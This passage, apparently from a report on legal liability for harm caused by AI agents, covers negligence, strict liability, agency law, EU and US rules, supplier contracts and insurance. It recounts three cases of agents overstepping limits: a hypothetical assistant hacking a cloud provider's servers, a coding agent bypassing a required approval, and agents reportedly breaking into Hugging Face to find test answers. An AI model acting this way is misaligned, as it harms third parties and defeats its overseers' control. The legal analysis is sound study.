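If none of the individuals did anything seriously wrong, the company itself may still be responsible. According to *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009), the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a group can be morally responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees think philosophers reach such conclusions too quickly, and that the conclusions result partly from how philosophers look for individual responsibility.

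In practice, it may not matter who is right. Thompson observes that we can fine an organisation or condemn its behaviour whether or not it is a moral agent. He objects to holding only the organisation responsible. He criticises the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks for deliberately avoiding individual blame. One of its chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have destroyed the commission and its credibility. Thompson understands the political reasons but thinks the omission made the report less useful to later decision makers. If the manager's company concludes only that "the process failed", it will avoid blaming her unfairly, but it will also excuse whoever decided that a sentence in a prompt was enough protection for €50,000 payments.

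Thompson suggests making specific people responsible for the organisation's design in future. They would monitor how it works and change it, or recommend changes, where it could foreseeably cause harm. If they neglected this, we would know whom to blame for the next failure, even if many others had contributed to it. He admits that it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by adding more people.

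These overseers need both independence and detailed knowledge, which are hard to combine. The engineer who connected the payment agent to its suppliers knows it best but would be judging their own work. An outside auditor would have no such conflict but might not think to ask about compaction. The finance manager would be a poor choice unless the company trained her and gave her the authority to stop the agent. Without both, the company would be making her responsible for something she still could not see.

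## Who must compensate the person harmed?

A court can order a company to pay compensation without deciding whether the finance manager deserves blame. In the misdirected payment, the payee can demand its €38,000 without knowing what failed, because it has a contract with her company and the money never arrived. Someone who has no contract with anyone in the chain is in a much weaker position, since they usually have to show who did something wrong and the evidence is in other people's logs.

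IMDA's working group invented such a case in May 2026 to test how the law would apply. Alice has a personal assistant, an agent from company Y that operates a computer for her. A cloud provider, Z, stores a document containing her name, phone number and card details. She has told the assistant to ask before it does anything sensitive or drastic. She tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance at that time, so the assistant breaks into Z's servers to get the document. The break-in prolongs the outage and makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. According to the assistant's written reasoning, this was a drastic step and it would normally have asked, but Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

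The group also heard about a real case that makes the story more plausible. A coding agent needed the head of engineering's approval to release a bug fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval and released the fix.

### Negligence

Negligence is the usual claim against a stranger whose carelessness caused harm. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss was not too remote. Z and its customers could try this claim against Alice, Y, the model's developer or the provider of the browser tool.

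In Singapore, a duty of care depends on whether harm was foreseeable, how close the parties' relationship was (proximity), and policy considerations. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the four could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. Proximity was the problem, because Y had never heard of those customers and a duty to them would come close to a duty to the whole world. But companies like Y arguably should have such people in mind, since they build products for use at scale and routinely patch them. Some members also argued that the more control a company has over an agent, the closer its relationship to the agent's potential victims.

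The group assessed whether anyone breached a duty by asking what each party could reasonably have done with the parts it controlled. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclosed where that training falls short. Y could have tested whether the assistant respects its limits, and built in better ways for Alice to supervise it. The tool provider seems least likely to have breached a duty, because its software clicked where the model told it to. Alice only had to behave like a "reasonable non-technical user". She had already told the assistant to ask first, and having to watch it all night would have defeated the purpose of using it. A court could reduce Z's compensation if Z had been careless about its own security. The group assumed that Z met industry standards, but wondered whether services that agents use should now take precautions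 against agents.

Causation is even harder to establish. The assistant's written reasoning suggests that a clearer instruction from Alice would have made no difference, since the assistant considered her instruction and went ahead anyway. But such text does not always accurately explain the action, and the break-in may have resulted from the model's training, Y's design and Alice's prompt together. Some members thought a claimant might find it nearly impossible to prove what went wrong in the trained part of a system. An expert with time and access can examine ordinary code for errors, but nobody can say definitively how many examples it takes to train a model properly.

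A loss is too remote to be compensated if nobody could reasonably have foreseen that type of harm. How the harm came about generally doesn't matter. A company that deploys a trading agent should expect that the agent may lose money, so the company may be liable even if the agent caused the losses by stealing from other users. But a break-in at a cloud provider is arguably a different type of harm from any that people expect from an assistant that books classes. Some members of the group replied that unexpected actions are foreseeable because everyone knows agents do unexpected things. The group's paper treats this argument as too loose unless someone defines the type of harm, which seems right.

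Events also change what is foreseeable. Two months after the paper came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for test answers. A developer would now find it much harder to argue that an agent hacking a third party to finish its task was unforeseeable.

### Paying without fault

The group accepted that everyone in Alice's case might have taken reasonable care. A negligence claim would then fail, leaving Z's customers with losses they did nothing to cause. Under strict liability, the customers would not have to prove fault.

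The common law already imposes strict liability in some cases. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a landowner's reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the landowner was liable even though he had not been negligent. Some members saw a useful parallel with an agent that strays from its instructions. Others were wary of classing agents as dangerous things, the category this rule covers.

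Members also disagreed about whether to create a strict liability rule for agents. Supporters said it would compensate victims without making them trace a fault through training, design and deployment, and would encourage companies to limit what their products can do. Opponents worried that companies would avoid markets where the risk was open-ended, that users would become careless, and that companies that had invested in testing would be treated no better than those that hadn't.

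The last objection is weaker than it looks, because a company that tests well should have fewer accidents to pay for. It therefore still has a financial incentive to test, although The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* goes as far as saying that the incentive to test properly disappears. The worry about open-ended risk is more serious, because one agent can harm thousands of strangers in a night. The group discussed ways to limit that risk, such as applying strict liability only to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent.

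### "The AI did it"

Whatever rule applies, a defendant might argue that the software acted by itself. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could book at full price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days, and the airline refused to pay. According to The Business Times, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own statements. The tribunal found this argument "remarkable", treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt.

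The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked or who had built it, because Moffatt was a customer who had relied on a statement on the airline's own site, and one company was clearly responsible for that site. If the wrong answer had come from an outside firm's database, Moffatt would still have won, but the decision would not have settled how much Air Canada could recover from that firm.

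California adopted a similar principle in AB 316, a statute that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to a legal blog post on Mondaq, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, objects that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 does not specify which of them loses the defence. On a plain reading, all of them do, if each developed, modified or used the AI. That leaves open how they share the loss and whether any of them was careless. In the misdirected payment, A could not argue that its orchestrator had acted autonomously, but it could argue that C's registry was wrong. C would have no use for the forbidden defence,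 because a registry that returns an old account number may contain no AI.

### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, and can create obligations for the principal. The principal may have given the agent actual authority, or may have led outsiders to believe that the agent had it (apparent authority). A principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may also be bound by it (ratification). According to the blog post on Mondaq, US courts will probably apply these categories to AI. For example, a user's settings could be evidence of actual authority, and a chatbot on a company's website could have apparent authority.

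But the software itself cannot be the agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A company therefore can't claim that its program exceeded its authority, as it might claim about an employee. Nearly every US state has also adopted a uniform law under which an "electronic agent" can form a binding contract that no human has reviewed.

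A company that supplies AI can be its customer's legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim on the theory that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The decision did not establish that Workday had discriminated, but it suggests that a supplier may be directly liable to an outsider if its customer has handed it a whole function, such as rejecting applicants. A supplier like C, which only provides a bank account number, is harder to describe as its customer's agent.

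Contracts also raise the question of whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a glitch at a cryptocurrency exchange led one trader's algorithm to sell Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted to undo the trades because the other side's price was an obvious mistake. Singapore's highest court looked at what the algorithm's programmer knew when writing it, found no knowledge of the mistake, and held the trades binding. A dissenting judge asked instead whether any reasonable trader would have recognised the trades as an error. IMDA's group left open which approach suits AI agents. The majority's approach works poorly for agents because the programmer may never have contemplated the choice the agent made. The dissenting judge's approach would handle that better but make it less certain which deals will stand.

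For harm to strangers, the closest doctrine is an employer's liability for its employees. The main obstacle to applying it to AI agents is that it requires an employee. In a draft statement on AI harms from early 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on English law and technology, takes the view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person, but that people who build or use one can be liable for their own negligence. Srinivasan argues instead that the doctrine breaks down when agents from different companies delegate to one another, because nobody authorised the specific actions, but employers are often liable for actions they never authorised.

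The doctrine does protect one human in the chain, the finance manager. If her careless approval harmed a stranger, the stranger would normally sue her employer rather than her.

### Claimants who cannot identify the cause

California's Supreme Court has twice helped claimants who could prove that somebody had harmed them but not who had done it. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient had his appendix removed under anaesthetic and woke with an injured shoulder. He could not know what had happened during the operation, so he sued the doctors, the nurses and the hospital's owner. The court held that everyone who had controlled his body or the instruments that might have injured him could be called on to explain their conduct. At the second trial, the defendants said they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury. The judge still found against them, and an appeal court upheld the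 decision.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired shotguns at a quail in the direction of a third member of their party, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both shooters had been careless, but the injured man could not prove whose pellet had hit him. The court required each shooter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and held both liable because neither could.

*Summers* would fit some agent failures well. Suppose D and the scoring service had both released updates carelessly in the same week, either update could have deleted the score, and nobody could tell from the surviving logs which one did. Both companies would be at fault, as both hunters were, and the innocent party should not lose merely because of a gap in the logs. *Summers* fits less well as the number of suppliers grows. Each of the two hunters was as likely as not to have fired the pellet, but each of ten suppliers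 might have only a one in ten chance of being the cause. The same court faced this problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which concerned a drug that about 200 companies had made, and let the claimant recover from each defendant according to its share of the market. That method doesn't work for a registry, a model and a connector, because they are not interchangeable as the pills were.

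Z's customers are more like the patient in *Ybarra*, since they don't know whether anyone was careless. But the analogy is imperfect, because the patient's injury was of a kind that seldom happens unless someone is careless, whereas agents can do harm even when everyone has taken reasonable care. The medical staff had also accepted responsibility for an unconscious man and worked on him together, so they might have known what their colleagues did. The tool provider had no relationship with Z's customers and could not inspect the model.

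The rule might work better for software in one respect, because a supplier with a complete log could often clear itself quickly, whereas the staff in *Ybarra* had only their memories. Suppliers would then have a reason to keep good records, since those without any could be held liable if they could not clear themselves. But B and E, which did nothing wrong in the misdirected payment, would have to pay lawyers and engineers to prove it. No court has settled whether either case extends to AI suppliers, and both concerned physical injury, which courts generally compensate more readily than lost money.

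### Components that an agent chooses

Claimants can also bring a product liability claim, which requires them to prove that a product was defective rather than that a particular company was careless. US courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let such claims against an AI chatbot company go forward.

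Under the usual US rule, the company that assembles a product is liable for defects in it, including defects in parts it bought. The maker of a part is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the maker had a substantial role in fitting it into a product that turned out to be defective. Srinivasan points out that this rule assumes somebody chose the parts in advance. An orchestrator may select another company's agent while running, so the orchestrator's developer could argue that it never assembled the thing that caused the harm.

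Srinivasan's suggestions include a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility. This has merit because the victim would know whom to sue, and because the developer decides how freely its software may choose and what it does with bad replies. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that a customer had connected an unsuitable tool against its advice, in which case holding the developer responsible would be unfair. However, the presumption would help only if the victim could identify the orchestrator, which Z's customers could perhaps do only after Z had traced the break-in to Y's product.

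### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), goes further in relieving claimants of the need to find the faulty component. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the original date of 9 December, which still appears in many summaries.) Software is a product under these rules, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that this includes cloud software and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own brand on somebody else's product or develops a product for its own use. A business whose engineers assemble an agent for its accounts department could therefore be a manufacturer.

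Suppose that Alice's assistant, once inside Z's servers, also permanently deleted the family photographs of a customer called Ben. Ben sues Y. He has to prove that the assistant was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The court can consider how the product interacts with other products and whether it continues to learn after sale. Few people would expect a booking assistant to hack a server, so Ben has a good argument that the assistant was defective.

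Once Ben has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order Y to disclose relevant records, subject to limits of proportionality and protection for trade secrets. It can also order Y to present them in an understandable form, which matters when the record is thousands of lines of tool calls. The court presumes that the assistant was defective if Y fails to disclose the records, or if Ben shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

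If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for him to prove a defect or the causal link, he only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. Y can rebut all of these presumptions.

Ben does not need to know whether the fault was in the model, the browser tool or Y's own code. Y is liable for defective components that it integrated or allowed others to integrate, and the maker of such a component is also liable. Liability is joint and several, so Ben can claim the full amount from either of them. Y cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party's act contributed to the harm, and it cannot rely on a disclaimer against Ben. After paying Ben, Y can seek a contribution from the component's maker, unless the maker was a small software company and Y had agreed to waive that right.

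Y can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Developers of unpredictable models will very likely try this defence. Y can also avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after it supplied the product, unless the defect came from software or an update under its control. A supplier that introduces a defect by changing a model without telling customers therefore cannot rely on the model having been sound when sold.

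The rules on components also partly solve Srinivasan's problem. A component can be a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The Directive's preamble gives the example of live traffic data for a navigation system, and bank details from C's registry seem comparable. But Y is liable for a component only if Y supplied or integrated it, or consented to somebody else doing so. Under the preamble, merely making a connection technically possible is not consent. If Y wrote an orchestrator that chooses from Y's own list of tools, Y has surely consented to all of them. If the orchestrator uses the Model Context Protocol to find a tool that nobody at Y has heard of, lawyers could argue either way about consent.

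The biggest limits are that only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Claims can't cover property used only for work or data used for professional purposes.

| Who suffers | Loss | Claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | Deleted family photographs | Yes |
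| Another customer of Z | Savings lost to identity thieves | Probably not, because the assistant leaked her data but did not destroy or corrupt it |
| Z | Downtime and lost business | No, because Z is a company |
| A car rental firm that used PocketOS | Lost bookings | No, because the firm used the data for business |

The Singapore group's original case did not include Ben's photographs. Without them, the table implies that probably nobody would be entitled to compensation under the Directive, unless one of the victims had become ill. The identity-theft victims might have a claim under data protection law, which the Directive does not affect.

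### Gaps between countries

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many will be late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported in early November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes Germany as well advanced. Ireland's government has said it will meet the deadline, but it had not published a draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

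Delay matters because a directive does not normally create obligations between private parties until a country has put it into national law. If the national law is late, Ben might have to use the old rules, with help from judges who try to interpret them in line with the new ones. Even countries that meet the deadline will have somewhat different rules. Eversheds Sutherland notes that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which makes the presumption easier to obtain.

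A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of the losses that the first one leaves out, but the European Commission withdrew it after proposing it in 2022. It dealt with fault-based claims and would have let both businesses and individuals use disclosure and, in some cases, rely on a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

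Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation, and the right to sue the liable party's insurer directly. If "anyone" includes companies that have lost only money, the decree may already help some claimants whom the Directive excludes.

The United Kingdom is considering a change similar to the EU's. On 8 October 2026, its Law Commission proposed bringing software and AI systems under the country's strict product liability rules. The consultation is open until 14 January 2027 and the Commission expects to report late that year, so any new law would come after that.

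### Proposals in the US Congress

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Dickinson Wright explains that the senators think an extension is necessary because the existing law generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which is difficult to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking into something.

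According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover operators that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but did not take reasonable precautions. The developer test is fairly clear and would suit Alice's case. The operator test is odder, because recklessness normally means that a person knew of a risk and ignored it. A court would have to decide whether the agent can be reckless or whether the word describes the operator. If it describes the operator, Alice is probably not liable, since she told the assistant to ask first.

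The bill is still only a proposal, listed on 18 November in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) alongside Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would also let people sue over hacking by agents. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) dates to 21 July, is a different bill, about giving verified agents access to online platforms.

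None of these bills would cover a payment to the wrong account, because no hacking was involved. The AI LEAD Act might come closer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes it as creating a federal product liability claim for harm that AI systems cause, a much broader category than hacking.

### The misdirected payment under two regimes

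Suppose the finance manager's company has now paid the right supplier and wants its €38,000 back. It can ask whoever received the first payment to return it, since most legal systems require people to give back money that reached them by mistake. If that person has disappeared, the company has to seek compensation from its own suppliers.

In a negligence claim under Singapore law, C is the most promising defendant. Anyone would foresee that wrong bank details could send money to the wrong account, and the payment would have been correct if C had entered the right details. The company must still prove that C was careless, for example because C had received the payee's new details and not entered them. It must also establish that C owed it a duty of care. Its contract with C may count against it on this point, because courts are reluctant to use negligence to give a business protection that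 it could have negotiated. The company may have no contract with the scoring service, but that service worked correctly.

Suppliers A and D would rely on the but-for test, under which neither is liable. Many courts relax that test when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm, so the company might well succeed against them too. It could then usually collect the whole award from any one of the three suppliers, leaving that supplier to pursue the others. The court would probably reduce the award if the company had never tested what its agent does when no score arrives. If the judge put the company's share of the fault at a quarter, it would recover €28,500.

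The claim becomes much harder if the payee changed banks without telling anyone. C would not have been careless, and the company's case would depend entirely on whether the court relaxes the but-for test for suppliers D and A. *Summers v. Tice* would not help the company, because the court in that case didn't know which hunter had caused the injury. Here everyone knows what both suppliers did, and the dispute is about whether their actions count as causing the loss.

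Under the EU Directive the company has no claim, even if the connector or the orchestrator was defective, because it is not a natural person and money sent to the wrong account is not a listed type of damage. The second reason would also defeat a claim by a self-employed payee still waiting for the €38,000. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise describes companies that sell agents under their own brand as strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions would have been ideal for obtaining the logs of A, C and supplier D, but they do not apply to the kind of loss that an invoice-paying agent is most likely to cause. Unless national law offers something better, the company's chances depend mainly on its contracts with those suppliers.

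## What do contracts and regulators require before anything goes wrong?

The finance manager's company accepted its suppliers' terms, possibly by ticking a box, long before the €38,000 went astray. Those terms limit what the company can recover and which records it can demand. Regulators impose further duties, but few would apply to an agent that pays invoices.

### The terms suppliers offer

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make businesses that build on its models responsible for all activity under their accounts. These businesses must judge whether the model's outputs suit their purpose and whether a person should review them first. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and takes no responsibility for features that other companies offer through it.

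OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, deal with agents more directly. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, is responsible for what the agent does, and must provide oversight suited to the task. If the agent makes payments, the customer must also monitor its accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. OpenAI tells customers, in capital letters, not to enable an outside app unless they know and trust the application behind it and have read its terms. The finance manager could do that for D's connector but could hardly do it for the scoring service behind the connector.

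Customers have to look in OpenAI's main business agreement for terms on damages caps and changes to the service. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, covers the version dated 1 January 2026 on its page *OpenAI business terms*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | Customer is responsible for all activity under its account | Customer is responsible for actions the agent takes on its behalf |
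| Other companies' services | Not Anthropic's responsibility | Not OpenAI's responsibility |
| Cap on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Losses it will not pay for | Indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data | Indirect losses, including lost profits |
| Outsiders' claims it will cover | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
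| Logs | No section on access | Enterprise administrators may be able to see logs of their own users' activity |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for most changes to the terms | Notice of updates that materially reduce functionality, after which the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave |

The trade publication Reworked reports that every major enterprise AI provider declines to guarantee that outputs are accurate and excludes liability for consequential losses, and that providers typically cap damages at 12 months' fees.

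The cap would greatly reduce what the company could recover for the misdirected payment. Suppose that over the past year it paid €6,000 to A, €1,500 to C and €600 to supplier D, and that all three use terms like these. If it proved that all three were at fault, it could recover at most €8,100, about a fifth of its €38,000 loss, even if a judge would otherwise have awarded it €28,500. Suing for negligence instead of breach of contract would not help, because a cap like Anthropic's also applies to negligence and strict product liability. The suppliers could also argue that the loss was indirect, and if they succeeded, they would owe nothing.

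Liability limits are tighter for products still in testing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for a beta service at $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's liability to an outsider. Anthropic and OpenAI will both defend a customer if, for example, a copyright owner sues over text that their models produced, but neither promises to do so if an agent deletes a stranger's files. Even the copyright promise may not cover many agents built from several companies' parts, because Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its service with technology it did not provide, and OpenAI has a similar exception for outputs.

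Access to logs is a little better than the table suggests. Anthropic's customers keep their rights in what they send to the model and own what it returns, so a company that calls the API itself can save the whole exchange. But in the misdirected payment, A is probably the customer of the orchestrator's model developer, so the finance manager's company would have to ask A for the record. For some models, Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for safety reviews even if it had agreed to delete them, but that clause doesn't entitle a customer to an explanation of a failed run.

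Customers could not rely on either company's notice clause to learn that an agent might behave differently. Anthropic's clause covers changes to the terms, and OpenAI's covers lost functionality. A model that follows instructions slightly less often after an update has not obviously lost functionality.

Suppliers of tools have to consider agents that other companies built. Under Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026), a customer who gives an agent access to its account with Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, is responsible for everything the agent does there, including any costs. Vercel provides activity logs, but says it cannot determine afterwards which actions the customer knew about. Making the customer responsible seems fair, because Vercel sees only a valid key and doesn't know what the customer told the agent. Railway was in the same position when an agent used PocketOS's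 token. But a clause like Vercel's would not answer Crane's main complaint, that Railway's API deleted data immediately.

Some suppliers go further in shifting liability to customers. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes terms from the bank Chase that hold users responsible even if an agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". It also describes an agreement in which the software company Docker disclaims liability for an agent's actions, foreseeable or not, and requires customers to defend it against third-party claims. PromptArmor sells alerts about such clauses, so it has a reason to choose striking ones, but Docker's own terms for its AI agent, Gordon, also exclude all warranties and indemnities. By PromptArmor's account, another software company, Splunk, appears to accept liability for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence.

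### Whom a contract binds

A contract binds only the parties that agreed to it, a rule lawyers call privity. Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026), which summarises the Singapore working group's paper, gives privity and bargaining power as the two main limits on using contracts to allocate the risks of agents.

The payee in the misdirected payment never agreed to the terms of A, C or D, so the liability caps in those terms cannot reduce what the company owes the payee. In the Singapore group's example, the cloud provider's customers never accepted the terms of Y, the company that made Alice's assistant, so Y could not use those terms against them. People outside a contract normally cannot enforce it either, so if Y had promised Alice that the assistant would always ask before doing anything drastic, the people whose data leaked could not sue Y for breaking that promise.

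Contracts affect who pays in the end. If an outsider successfully sues a supplier that has an indemnity like the one PromptArmor attributes to Docker, the supplier can pass the bill to its customer. If the outsider sues the customer instead, the supplier's liability cap prevents the customer from passing most of the bill back. The customer pays either way, unless it goes bankrupt, in which case the outsider may have to pursue the supplier.

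Liability caps move risk towards whoever has the least bargaining power. Supplier A buys access to a model on standard terms and can recover no more from the model's developer than it paid in fees. If it promised its own customers more than that, it would have to cover the difference itself, so it copies the cap into its own terms. DataRobot's *AI Policy* (2026) passes on other obligations in the same way, by listing the terms of outside providers such as Anthropic and requiring customers to comply with them as though they were dealing with those providers directly. The finance manager's company is at the end of the chain and has nobody to pass the risk to, except perhaps an insurer.

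Larger customers can negotiate better terms. *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, advises companies with large contracts to seek higher liability caps, wider indemnities and rights to audit and explanation. The firm says buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not have this option yet, but it expects suppliers to offer more over time, as they did with cloud software.

Courts do not always enforce contract terms as written. In many countries a company cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion in a business's standard terms. A court may also disregard how a contract describes the parties' relationship. According to a survey by Loyal Agents, OpenAI's business agreement expressly denies any agency relationship. That may help OpenAI against its own customers, but it would not necessarily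 stop an outsider from arguing that a supplier had in fact acted for its customer, as the job applicant argued in *Mobley v. Workday*.

### Are disclaimers fair?

There is a good case for letting suppliers limit their liability. D charges perhaps €50 a month for its connector and doesn't know whether a customer will use it for payments of €38 or €38,000. The customer does know, so it can set a ceiling, telephone payees or buy insurance where the payments justify it. If D had to cover every loss, it would charge all its customers more, including those who only make small payments. One bad update could also drop the scores for every customer on the same day, and the combined losses might exceed everything D has ever earned. Without a cap, a small company might reasonably decide not to sell connectors.

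EM Law (2026) explains that disclaimers between businesses can limit liability or create a "contractual estoppel", which prevents a party from later denying something it accepted in the contract. A customer that agreed to check every output would find it hard to claim that it had relied on the supplier to get the outputs right.

The argument works well for risks that both sides understand. Both know that a model will sometimes misread an invoice, and the company can compare the amount with its purchase order. The argument is much weaker for the lost hold instruction, a risk that the company didn't know about and A could have reduced cheaply. If A can never owe a customer more than a year's fees, it has less reason to reduce that risk, although it still has a reputation to protect.

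Clifford Chance points out that the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves, but the contract makes the customer responsible if that behaviour breaks the law. The customer may then have to justify the agent's actions to a regulator or court without any right to see the logs, get the supplier's help with an investigation, or stop the agent while it runs. The lack of logs also weakens the few rights the contract gives. Liability caps often have an exception for gross negligence, for example, but the company could hardly prove that A was grossly negligent without A's records.

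Under a fairer contract, the customer would bear only the risks the supplier had specifically described, and the supplier would give the customer the relevant logs when something went wrong.

### Insurance

A company can insure against losses it cannot pass to a supplier, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, if they arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion for directors' liability and professional liability policies, which covers any claim that arises from the use, deployment or development of AI.

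These exclusions could leave a company uninsured if its agent damages someone's property, but they would make little difference to the misdirected payment, because general liability insurance does not normally cover money sent to the wrong account. Crime insurance usually requires theft or fraud, and nobody deceived the agent. Cyber policies vary, but many cover losses from an attack or an outage, and all the systems involved were running. The suppliers may have professional liability insurance, but it pays only what they legally owe, so a contractual cap on their liability also limits what the insurer pays.

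Some insurers sell cover for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI products that perform worse than they did when the insurer first assessed them. The policy could help a company whose supplier had switched to a weaker model without notice. It would be less useful if the agent had always paid when no score arrived, because its performance would not have declined.

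Insurers are used to accidents that affect a few customers at a time, but a fault in a popular AI model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Insurers may also be unable to tell from the outside whether an agent is safe to insure. Standard contracts give buyers no reason to demand good logs and tested limits from suppliers, but insurers could create one by offering lower premiums to companies that have both.

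### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, puts its heaviest duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. In the misdirected payment, A is probably a provider and the finance manager's company is probably a deployer. If the company's own engineers had built the agent, it would be both.

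High-risk systems include AI in products such as medical devices, and stand-alone systems for a list of sensitive purposes, including recruitment, access to education, assessing individuals' creditworthiness, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Paying a company's invoices is not on the list, so most of these duties would not apply to the finance manager's agent. But they would apply if her company used a similar agent to shortlist job applicants.

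The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, postponed them. The Omnibus was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all the duties in the following table.

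| Article | Who must act | Duty | What the deployer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system to log events that are relevant to risks and monitoring | Nothing directly, but a record exists |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that cover the system's abilities, limits and foreseeable risks, and how to collect and interpret its logs | The most of any of these |
| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override it and stop it | Whatever the oversight tools display |
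| 25 | Provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give the provider | Nothing, unless the provider passes it on |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Only what those logs contain |

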